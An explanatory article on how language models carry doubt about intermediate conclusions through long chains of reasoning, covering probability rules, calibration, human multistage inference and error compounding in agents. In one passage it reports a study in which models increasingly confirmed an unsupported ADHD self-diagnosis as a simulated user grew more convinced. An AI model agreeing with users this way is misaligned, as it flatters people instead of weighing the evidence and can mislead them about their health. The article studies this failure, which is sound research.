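# Tracking the support behind intermediate conclusions in long model reasoning

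## What it means to keep track of support

Large language models answer hard questions better when they write out some reasoning first. Along the way, they reach intermediate conclusions that later steps use as premises. Some rest on good evidence, others on a single report or a guess. A model keeps track of support if it still distinguishes well-supported conclusions from weakly supported ones when a later step relies on them, and if that distinction affects the answer.

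### How a model comes to read its own conclusions

Language models, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls next-token predictors, produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has generated so far (Ou, Liang and colleagues, *The Origins of Stochasticity*, 2026). A decoding procedure picks one token, often with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The computation then runs again on the longer text, so the model's own earlier sentences become part of its input, alongside the user's question.

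Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed how much a model can gain from writing out intermediate steps. Their prompts included a few worked examples that showed such steps, and the models then wrote their own for new problems. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 16% to 47%. The text a model writes while working towards an answer is still called a chain of thought.

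Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering without being prompted to do so. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes the common method, in which the model attempts mathematics and coding problems and earns rewards that a program can check automatically. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's models learn through such training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

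One pass through a network has a fixed number of layers and therefore a fixed depth of computation. Writing a token and feeding it back in adds depth. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how much models rely on this written text. They let open reasoning models write their chains on two sets of competition mathematics problems, then erased the chains just before the models answered. Accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82. Shuffling the sentences of the chain did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. So the final step seems to depend on the results that the sentences state, and hardly at all on the order in which the model reached them.

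The wording of an intermediate result therefore matters, but later passes also use internal states that the network computed at earlier positions. A doubt that was never written down may persist in those states for a while. It is lost when only the text is passed on, for instance as a summary for another model.

### An example, and what "support" means in it

Suppose someone asks a model whether a delivery will be late. The model finds one news report that a supplier's plant has closed, and reasons from there:

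- **A:** the plant is closed. Given the one report, the probability is 0.8.
- **C:** a part will run out. If A is true, the probability is 0.75.
- **D:** the delivery will slip. If C is true, the probability is 0.9.

A and C are intermediate conclusions, meaning claims that the model reaches during the reasoning and later uses as premises. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes claims by how they are used, in a study of agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. An agent that types a candidate's name into a search query is only exploring, but once it treats that name as a settled premise, it has committed itself, and a lack of evidence can do harm.

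The support for a claim is how probable the available evidence and reasoning make it. The example uses numbers, but coarser grades are enough for some purposes. Wang and colleagues, for instance, graded support as direct, weak, missing or conflicting. A single report that nobody has followed up would probably count as weak.

Support is easy to confuse with truth, but a conclusion can have either without the other. Even if the plant turns out to be open, 0.8 may still have been the right probability given the evidence. The US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), observed that careful analysis can be completely wrong and careless analysis completely right. Similarly, 36.9% of the successful agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied contained at least one error, a category that includes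 unsupported and premature commitments as well as plain mistakes.

A model's stated confidence, written as a number or in words such as "clearly" and "perhaps", can change even when the evidence does not. *When conviction outpaces evidence* reports a test on adults' self-assessment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In five-turn conversations, the simulated user either supplied more clinical evidence or only grew more convinced of having the disorder. The share of replies that confirmed the diagnosis without support rose from 4.9% to 33.3% when only the conviction grew, and from 4.2% to 7.6% when the clinical evidence grew. The user asked directly for confirmation in the fifth turn, which explains some of the larger increase, but a broader measure of diagnostic overreach had already tripled by the fourth turn.

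The last confusion matters most for chains. The 0.75 beside C measures the strength of the inference from A to C, not the support for C, because it leaves out the chance that A is false. Similarly, the 0.9 beside D is the probability of a late delivery if the part has run out. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, kept the two apart by asking models after every step for both the probability that this step was correct and the probability that every step so far was correct.

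### Calibration and AUROC

Checking whether 0.8 was the right figure for the plant takes many cases, because claims with a support of 0.8 should come true about four times in five. Calibration is this agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. *Learning patient-level prediction models across multiple healthcare databases* gives the example of ten patients, each with a stated risk of 10%, of whom one should have the outcome if the prediction is well calibrated. Similarly, if a model attaches 0.8 to fifty intermediate conclusions and forty are true, its figures are calibrated. If only thirty are true, the real rate is 0.6 and the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

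AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The measure is common in medicine, and *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, a study of breast cancer prediction, defines it in the same way for malignant and benign cases.

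Suppose a chain has two wrong steps, to which the model assigns error probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10, and three correct steps, to which it assigns 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. There are six ways to pair a wrong step with a correct one. The wrong step at 0.40 has a higher error probability than all three correct steps, and the one at 0.10 has a higher error probability than only the correct step at 0.05. The model therefore ranks four of the six pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC of about 0.67.

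Ou and colleagues treat calibration and ranking as separate objectives. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. If it assigns 0.8 to all fifty of its conclusions and forty are true, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because ties count as half, and a reader cannot use the scores to find the ten false conclusions. If it instead assigns 0.99 to every correct step and 0.98 to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but anyone who takes the 0.98 at face value will be badly misled. Deciding which step to recheck requires good ranking, while working out how much to doubt the final answer requires calibrated probabilities.

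### How the answer becomes 0.9

The written reasoning about the delivery might be: "The plant is closed. The part will therefore run out. Without the part, the delivery is 90% likely to be late."

The 0.9 is the probability of D given C, but the person who asked will read it as the probability that the delivery will be late. The model dropped the doubt about A and C when it wrote both down as plain facts. From then on, nothing in the text shows that the whole chain depends on one news report. Someone who checked only whether the last line follows from the line before it would find no error. The probability of a late delivery is lower than 0.9, unless the delivery would be just as likely to be late with the part in stock.

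A result like this can have more than one cause, so it helps to ask separately whether the model detects that a step is weak, whether information about the weakness is still available when a later step relies on that step, and whether it changes the model's conclusion.

Suppose the model doesn't notice that the news report is doubtful, treats it as nearly certain, and gives A a probability of 0.99. It may then use 0.99 wherever A appears and combine it correctly with the other figures, but the answer will still be too high because the model never accounted for the doubt. If the user remarks that the newspaper is unreliable, the same model correctly lowers its answer. Theron tested models in a similar way, checking separately whether they noticed their own errors and whether they acted on a doubt that the experimenter had inserted.

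Another model does notice the uncertainty. It writes that one report suggests the plant is closed, with a probability of perhaps 80%. After several pages on stock levels and shipping routes, it returns to its main argument and begins, "With the plant closed, ...". If asked about the report, the model will still put the probability at 80%, and if reminded of that figure at the right moment, it will revise the forecast. But it didn't take the doubt into account when it reused the claim.

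A model may also state its doubts but not account for them in its conclusion. It writes that the plant is closed, adds that this is only 80% likely, expresses similar doubt about the part, and still gives a final probability of 0.9. This is probably the hardest of the three failures for a reader to catch, because the text looks careful.

Sometimes a conclusion should stay the same even when a premise behind it is uncertain. *Influence of Emotionally Charged Information on Category-Based Induction*, a study of human judgment, gives the example of a half-covered object on a desk that could be a pen or a pencil. Either will do for jotting down a note, so the uncertainty doesn't matter. But signing a legal document requires a pen, so the uncertainty should carry over to whether the object will do. Likewise, in the delivery case, if the user had asked which supplier to call for news, the answer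 would be the same whether or not the plant is closed. So a test of whether a model accounts for its uncertainty must first establish how much the answer should have changed.

The final answer alone does not show which failure occurred, and each needs a different fix. A better critic of individual steps would help the first model but do little for the others. A record of what each conclusion depends on would help the second model. The third already has that information, so the record would add little.

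### Where nobody can check every step

People make the same mistake, and one well-documented case closely resembles the delivery example. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq, in which analysts judged that the country had renewed production of chemical weapons agents and had stockpiled as much as 500 metric tons. That judgment rested largely on an earlier one, that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002, which in turn rested largely on a judgment that the presence of a particular kind of tanker truck was a possible sign of weapons activity. The committee called this "layering". It considered building on earlier judgments legitimate and often useful, but objected that the analysts had not carried the uncertainty of those judgments forward. As a result, readers got the impression of a growing programme and could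 not see how little direct reporting supported it.

Doctors use the term diagnostic momentum for a related problem, in which a tentative diagnosis is treated as more certain as it passes from one clinician to the next. *Functional Neurological Symptom Disorder Obscured by Incomplete Diagnostic Communication* describes a patient who received high-dose steroids for an autoimmune nerve disorder that was only ever suspected. The case report argues that a provisional diagnosis can anchor all later judgments because clinicians tend to trust earlier specialist work. It records no adverse effects in this patient, but such treatment carries risks, and anchoring can delay the right diagnosis.

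Language models now do this kind of work at length and faster than people can follow. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) notes that the usual method of generating training examples for research agents does not explicitly verify key intermediate results, which lets early errors spread and accumulate. Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 runs by agents built on three models from 2025 and found errors in 67.7% of them. They write that later steps often reuse earlier claims "as if they were established facts".

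To find those errors, two language models first proposed candidates in each run, and human experts then read the full record and confirmed or corrected the proposals. Seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on this, or at least 45 minutes per run even with the models' help. People use research agents largely to avoid spending that time.

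## How doubt should pass from premises to conclusions

In the delivery example, the model's answer of 0.9 was too high because it didn't reflect the doubt about the plant and the part. Probability theory provides a standard for how much doubt the answer should have reflected, and both people and models fail to meet that standard.

### The delivery example worked through

The example has three figures: 0.8 for the closed plant, 0.75 for the part running out if the plant is closed, and 0.9 for a late delivery if both of those hold. Under the chain rule, the probability that several things are all true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. With a vertical bar for "given":

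P(A and C and D) = P(A) × P(C | A) × P(D | A and C) = 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.54

The rule does not assume that the steps are independent, since each factor already takes the earlier steps as true.

The 0.54 is the probability that events follow this whole route, from closed plant to missing part to late delivery. The user only asked whether the delivery will be late, and a strike or bad weather could also delay it. The plant is closed and the part runs out with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for all other cases. Suppose that in those cases the delivery slips one time in five. Then:

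P(D) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

The model's reasoning did not include that 0.2. Without it, the answer could be anywhere from 0.54 (if the delivery is never late otherwise) to 0.94 (if it always is).

This range widens as a chain grows. After the first inference, the probability that the part runs out lies between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on how often it would run out with the plant open. One inference later, the range for the delivery is twice as wide. *Degradation in Probability Logic* examines how adding premises makes conclusions less precise in several forms of argument. If a chain starts from a premise that is certain and has twenty inferences of 0.9 each, the final claim could have any probability from 0.12 to 0.99. So a reasoner who never considers what happens if a premise fails learns very little from a long chain, and would be wrong to take the product, 0.12, as the answer.

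### Premises whose dependence is unknown

The chain rule needs conditional probabilities. Often a reasoner has only a separate figure for each claim and no idea how the claims are related. For two claims, the Fréchet bounds give the possible range:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Mueller and Pearl's *Fréchet Inequalities* traces these bounds to George Boole and Augustus De Morgan in the 1850s, whose work Maurice Fréchet formalised in 1935. Two claims with probabilities 0.8 and 0.75 are false with probabilities 0.2 and 0.25. If they are never false together, both are true with probability 0.55. If the second is false whenever the first is, both are true with probability 0.75. Independence gives 0.6, one of the possible values in between.

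The logician Ernest Adams extended this kind of reasoning to whole arguments. Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false. They state that in a deductively valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. This is because the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties.

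We can treat the three figures in the delivery example as the probabilities of three premises: the plant is closed; if the plant is closed, the part will run out; if the part runs out, the delivery will slip. Together they entail that the delivery will slip. Their uncertainties are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.1, which add up to 0.55, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.45. We can't guarantee a higher minimum without knowing how the premises depend on each other.

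That is lower than the 0.54 from the chain rule because the figures now mean something different. In the chain rule, the 0.25 chance that the part does not run out applies only when the plant is closed, so it adds 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 to the total doubt. The last 0.1 applies only when the plant is closed and the part has run out, so it adds 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The total doubt is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.46, so both methods give 0.54.

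Adams's result covers only valid arguments, and "the plant is closed, so the part will run out" is not valid as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives a typical inductive argument, from a thousand white swans to the conclusion that all swans are white. Every premise of that argument could be certain and the conclusion still doubtful. A reasoner who wants to use the bound has to add the missing premise, such as "if the plant is closed, the part will run out", and say how probable it is.

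When a valid argument has few premises, little probability is lost. If two premises each have probability 0.999, the conclusion has probability at least 0.998. Adams and Levine point out that it takes many near-certain premises to produce a large loss, as in the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, the claim that a given ticket will lose has probability 0.999. Each claim's uncertainty is 0.001, so the thousand uncertainties add up to 1, and together the claims entail that no ticket will win, which is certainly false.

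### Chains and converging lines

In a chain, every step has to hold, so doubt accumulates. The US Army psychologists Johnson and Halpin (1974) write in *Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* that confidence in a conclusion cannot exceed confidence in the weakest step. This limit applies to a single chain, but a conclusion may have other support. Cheeseman argues in *In Defense of Probability* that one proof is enough in logic, whereas someone reasoning with probabilities has to find and combine all the relevant paths from the evidence to the hypothesis.

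Independent pieces of evidence for the same claim reduce doubt about it. Suppose the plant was as likely to be closed as open before the news report appeared. To raise the probability of closure to 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, the report must be four times as likely to appear if the plant is closed as if it is open. If a second, equally reliable newspaper sends its own reporter and also finds the plant closed, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Doubt about the closure falls from 0.2 to 0.06, and with the other figures unchanged, the probability of a late delivery rises from 0.62 to 0.69.

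Now suppose the second newspaper copied the first. Its report would have appeared whether or not the plant was closed, so it adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.8. A reader who counts both reports will wrongly arrive at 0.94. Even the possibility of copying weakens the second report as evidence. Suppose each newspaper, when it investigates for itself, reports a closure 80% of the time if the plant is closed and 20% of the time if it is open, and there is an even chance that the second one copied. The second report then has a probability of 0.9 if the plant is closed and 0.6 if it is open. That multiplies the odds by only 1.5, to 6 to 1, and raises the probability to 0.86, which is less than half the increase an independent report would give.

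Two arguments can also share a premise without sharing any wording. For example, the closure might also threaten the delivery through a shortage of drivers, again with probability 0.54. If the two routes were independent, at least one would hold with probability 0.79. But both depend on the plant being closed, and each holds with probability 0.675 if it is. If they are otherwise independent, the overall probability that at least one holds is 0.8 × (1 − 0.325²) = 0.72. More routes of this kind could bring the figure close to 0.8 but never above it, because they all fail if the news report is wrong.

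A reasoner has to trace two lines of support to their origins to tell whether they are independent. It can't do this if the text gives a claim without its source.

### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion have had a long dispute about how doubt accumulates in a chain. Alvin Plantinga raised the problem against historical arguments for the central doctrines of Christianity, including one by Richard Swinburne, who answers him in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*. Plantinga's argument goes roughly as follows:

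1. A historical case for these doctrines must first show that God probably exists, using only background knowledge that does not presuppose it.
2. It must then add further claims, such as that God raised Jesus from the dead, each with some probability given the claims before it.
3. Each of these probabilities is below 1, so by the chain rule every added claim makes the whole less probable.
4. After several additions, the doctrines are therefore much less probable than the bare existence of God, even if every step looked strong.

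In an invented example, if God's existence had a probability of 0.9 and five further claims had 0.8 each, multiplying them would give a probability of about 0.29 for all six together.

The philosopher Timothy McGrew objected to the third step. William Lane Craig, who defends the historical argument, explains in Reasonable Faith's *Problem of Dwindling Probabilities* that Plantinga had added hypotheses while holding the evidence constant. A historian who adds the resurrection as a hypothesis also adds the evidence for it. With that evidence included, the probability that God raised Jesus could be higher than the earlier probability that God exists.

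The same thing can happen with the delivery. On the news report alone, the probability that the plant is closed is 0.8, and the probability that it is closed and the part will run out is 0.6. Suppose the model then checks the order system and sees that the supplier has cancelled its shipments. Suppose also that the probability of a cancellation would be 0.9 if the plant is closed and the part will run out, 0.3 if the plant is closed but the part will last, and 0.05 if the plant is open. The cancellation then raises the probability that the plant is closed and the part will run out to 0.89, which is higher than the 0.8 for the closure alone before the check. It also raises the probability of the closure to 0.98, so the longer claim is still less probable than the closure alone.

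Plantinga's arithmetic is right for any fixed body of evidence, where adding a claim can never raise the probability of the whole, but as McGrew points out, the evidence need not stay fixed. According to Craig, Plantinga accepted this analysis and said he had objected only to the way Swinburne first set out the argument, while Swinburne replied that he had meant an argument like McGrew's all along. Plantinga continued the exchange in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006), and McGrew and McGrew (2006) responded in the same journal issue with *On the historical argument*. When Thomas Crisp later tried to revive a version of the objection, McGrew (2018) answered in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* that nobody can judge a concrete body of evidence without examining it, and that the same reasoning would be absurd if applied to what we know about other people.

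If a model draws one consequence after another from a single news report, its evidence is fixed, so the probability that the whole chain is true can only go down. A model that searches for new evidence between steps may legitimately become more confident, provided that it also counts any evidence it finds against its earlier claims.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think multiplying probabilities along a chain is a bad habit in practice, even though the chain rule is correct. The main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver published in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of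 passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of winning the nomination.

Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people multiply the wrong probabilities. In Silver's forecast, the chance of Trump passing the fifth stage has to assume that he has already passed four, which would mean that most of what one believed about his weakness was wrong. Even forecasters who know this find it hard to revise their beliefs enough when they are only imagining the surprise. People also treat stages as necessary when there are ways around them. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's forecast, but Arbital's later *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth.

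People also avoid extreme probabilities, so someone can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. A reasoner who never goes above 0.95 for a single step will give a forty-step argument a probability of at most 0.13. For the whole argument to reach 0.9, the average step would need 0.997. Over two hundred steps, 0.99 per step gives 0.13 overall, while 0.999 gives 0.82. A model that multiplied its own step confidences would therefore need them to be accurate to the third decimal place, and how often real steps fail should be measured rather than guessed.

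Yudkowsky also criticised an estimate by the programmer Jeff Kaufman of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages, and that he had left out alternative routes because one was far more likely than the others. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter on his reply defended part of the criticism, noting that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and stay frozen successfully. If that did happen, it might be because cryonics had become a large and successful field, which would also make the later stages more likely to go well. Making all those adjustments is hard with about thirty stages.

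Kaufman's request for more examples is fair, because a single election chosen after the fact does not show how often such forecasts come out too low. But the error is easy to demonstrate. Suppose a model takes ten facts from one reference work, which is completely reliable with probability 0.8 and otherwise worthless. Multiplying the ten probabilities of 0.8 gives a 0.11 chance that all ten facts are true. The right answer is about 0.8, because if the first fact is true, the others almost certainly are too.

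Multiplying gives the right probability for a route when every stage is necessary and each figure is conditional on the earlier stages. The delivery calculation meets both conditions, so its 0.54 is correct for the route. It would be too low as a forecast of lateness, because a delivery can be late even if the plant is open. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite mistake, in which listing many alternative ways for something to happen can push its probability too high. If ten independent routes each have a true probability of 0.02, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.18, but a forecaster who puts each at 0.05 will get 0.40.

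### Accepting each step and accepting them all

People rarely put a number on their confidence in each step of their reasoning. They accept a claim as good enough, and a checker that approves steps one at a time does much the same. The preface paradox shows what can go wrong. In Makinson (1965), *The Paradox of the Preface*, a writer believes every statement in their new book. Readers have found errors in the writer's earlier books, so the writer has good reason to think this one contains errors too. It seems rational to believe each statement and also to believe that at least one is false, but these beliefs cannot all be true.

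Makinson's tentative solution is to distinguish between a rational belief and a rational set of beliefs. The example shows only that each of the author's beliefs is rational, and the paradox arises only if one takes this to mean that the set is rational too. Makinson admits the unwelcome consequence that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs has to change some of them, even though nothing is wrong with any one of them.

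Probabilities make this less puzzling. If a book contains 300 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them are true is about 5%. The author can therefore be confident in every page and still be nearly certain that the book contains a mistake. The delivery example shows this on a small scale. Someone who accepts anything with a probability above 0.7 will accept that the plant is closed, along with both inferences, but the whole route has a probability of only 0.54, well below the threshold.

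Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, concluded that the rule of joining separate conclusions into one is unreliable in uncertain inference, but he partly rehabilitated it as a "lossy" rule. Adams's sum gives the largest possible loss of probability. Fifty equally certain premises must each have a probability of at least 0.999 to guarantee that a conclusion validly drawn from them has a probability of at least 0.95, however the premises depend on one another. A standard strict enough for single steps can therefore be far too lenient for a long argument.

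### How people handle chains of inference

Psychologists began to study chains like these in the laboratory in the early 1970s. *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973) named a shortcut that people seem to use. At each stage, they treat the most likely possibility as true and go on from there. In the delivery example, this shortcut gives 0.9. Schum (1973), discussing the articles in the same journal issue, saw in them a growing awareness that many important inference problems are chained in this way.

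Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, reviewed the experiments that followed. Their example is a doctor who bases a diagnosis on the condition of a patient's lungs, but has to infer that condition from the sound the chest makes when thumped. In many single-stage tasks, people draw weaker conclusions than the evidence warrants. In chained tasks like this one, researchers consistently found that people draw stronger conclusions than the evidence warrants, and traced this to the best-guess strategy, which ignores how unreliable the data are.

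Johnson and Halpin tested the effect of adding stages by giving 18 enlisted soldiers 24 problems. In each, the soldiers had to estimate which of three equally likely types an unidentified enemy division was. In some problems they received information about the division itself. In others they knew only the type of a battalion, or of a company within a battalion, and had to work up to the division using the probabilities that linked each level to the next. The more stages there were between the information and the division, the more extreme the soldiers' estimates were compared with the correct ones.

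A second experiment that Johnson and Halpin report fits the best-guess account less well. Twenty-one people judged 60 problems based on reports from sources of varying reliability, and their odds were mostly too cautious. They lowered their odds for less reliable sources, but not by enough, and their odds for the least reliable ones were generally too high. Someone who took every report at face value would not have lowered their odds at all. So people seem to have some sense that unreliable sources deserve less weight, but use a poor rule to decide how much less.

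Johnson, Merchant and Keil later tested directly whether people ignore the less likely possibility, in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (2015). In one of their stories, a lake has lost two species. One kind of snail could have caused both losses, or two other kinds could have caused one each. Participants generally preferred the simpler explanation. They then judged how likely the lake was to have bacterial growth, which "occasionally" or "usually" accompanies each explanation. If people take both explanations into account, changing "occasionally" to "usually" for the less likely one should raise their estimates.

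The experiments differed in how much participants had to work out for themselves. In experiment 1, participants chose an explanation, and in experiment 2 they rated the probability of each. In experiment 3A, the researchers told them that one cause had a probability of about 65% and the other about 35%. In experiment 3B, the researchers also told them that "occasionally" meant about 20% of the time and "usually" about 80%. The table shows the average estimates, in percent, from participants who favoured the likelier cause or rated it at least as probable as the other.

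| Experiment | "Occasionally" for both | "Usually" for the likelier cause only | "Usually" for the less likely cause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7 | 71.7 | 48.5 |
| 2 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 59.3 |
| 3A | 66.0 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| 3B | 34.3 | 64.8 | 48.0 |

In the first three experiments, the less likely cause had no detectable effect. Experiment 2 is the clearest evidence, since its participants gave the less likely explanation an average probability of 34% and then reasoned as if it were impossible. In Experiment 1, people may have been nearly certain of the simpler explanation and so had good reason to ignore the other. Experiment 3A is weaker evidence because even the likelier cause moved the estimates by only about 5 points. A proportionate effect for the less likely cause would have been about 3 points, which would be hard to detect.

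In experiment 3B, where participants had all the numbers, they did use the less likely cause. By the law of total probability, the correct answers are 20, 59 and 41, so the less likely cause should have raised the estimates by 21 points. It raised them by about 14. Johnson and colleagues suggest that people who have all the figures may treat the task as a mathematics problem instead of relying on intuition. In *Belief digitization*, Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) found the same neglect across eight studies, and argue that it arises because people have trouble simulating what would happen in several hypothetical worlds.

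## How errors compound over many steps, and when they do not

As a chain of reasoning gets longer, it may contain more mistakes, and a careful reasoner should also have more doubt about the result. The number of mistakes and the degree of doubt are different quantities. If each of a hundred steps has a 0.99 probability of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chain rule gives a probability of 0.37 that all are right, even if the model made no mistakes. Someone who then checks every step and finds them all sound can drop the doubt, although the chain itself has not changed.

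We learn how much to doubt a chain of reasoning from how often similar chains have gone wrong, so it matters whether mistakes occur at a steady rate, whether one mistake makes another more likely, and how often models correct them.

The kind of error in a wrong step also matters. A native error is a step that is wrong in itself, such as a miscalculation. An inherited error follows correctly from an earlier wrong step. If the plant in the delivery example is actually open, "the part will run out" may be an inherited error, because the model reasoned correctly from a false premise. When reasoning is written in ordinary prose, telling the two apart requires a record of which steps relied on which.

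### The constant-error model

In the simplest model, every step is correct with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. The probability of success over t steps is then p to the power t. The length at which success falls to a chosen rate s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99, the chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps. With p = 0.999, it takes about 693. Keeping the chance of success at 90% limits the chain to about 10 steps at p = 0.99 and about 105 at p = 0.999.

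The AI researcher Yann LeCun popularized this argument in a 2023 debate at New York University, where he showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Nearly all language models are autoregressive, meaning that they generate each new piece of text based on what they have already written. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same formula to make a more hopeful point. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains less than one percentage point on a one-step test but can complete tasks ten times as long.

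For this calculation only, Sinha and colleagues assumed a constant error rate and no correction. Their experiments then showed that the error rate is not constant.

### Running sums with edited histories

Their task needs no planning and no outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updated its own previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so the score measures only native errors, not inherited ones.

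Sinha and colleagues first tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant per-turn accuracy p of about 0.955 would produce that result, but the models' accuracy fell as the run went on.

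Accuracy could fall over many turns because the context gets longer, or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, accuracy was still lower than at turn 1, so length alone does some harm. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even in the largest models.

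A model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way. The most likely continuation of a record full of errors may well be another error.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer. At turn 100, they were as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them toward correct answers rather than likely ones. The experiment also deleted earlier chains of thought from the context, so the models began their reasoning afresh at each turn, and it did not refer back to earlier totals.

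That last detail limits how far the result applies to longer arguments. All the words and their numbers were still in the context, so a model could presumably ignore its earlier totals and add up the list again. A model that builds on an earlier conclusion can't recheck it this way if the grounds for it are no longer in the context.

Other remedies helped less. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their previous total at each turn, the Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and often made mistakes in the check. Majority voting over several answers helped only slightly. Showing the model only its last few turns did help, but this works only for tasks like this one, where the latest total contains all the earlier information needed for the next step.

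In a separate test, the model received all the words at once and had to give the final sum. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in a single turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 completed no more than six steps. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, its step count implies about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These counts are from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

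Success still falls with length on the more realistic tasks measured in 2026. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer work, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, but no model completed more than 10% of those that took 137 to 163 minutes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lengthened tasks in four stages. In its embodied tasks, success fell from 93% to 7% for GPT-5 variants and from 96% to 4% for Claude 4. Neither result gives an error rate per step, because longer tasks may also contain harder steps.

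### One wrong number, carried on

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored different parts of a task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, worked through a ledger of 400 records. It had to number each record, add two integers, and flag any record code that had appeared before. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, it never miscounted, but its error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from about 0.002 per step in the first half of a run to 0.011 in the second. A single per-step error rate p therefore cannot describe both counting and recognising repeated codes.

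Serval then changed one of the model's own record numbers, adding 10 to it. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting correctly from the wrong number, so every later number was an inherited error. The earlier records were still in the context, but the model evidently didn't recount them. When each later message began with a reminder of the last correct number, all 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps.

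Placing a block of irrelevant text before each record also led to counting errors in all 20 runs, though it had little effect on the additions. So a value that a model copies forward from step to step can go wrong even when the model handles each new input as well as before.

### Mistakes come in clusters

Real agents make mistakes in bursts. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and scientific data analysis. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, so a well-supported guess that turned out false did not count.

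In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of the steps after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The errors are far from independent, but this doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next. Some stretches of a task are harder than others, and an agent stuck on one will make several mistakes in a row whether or not it reads the earlier ones.

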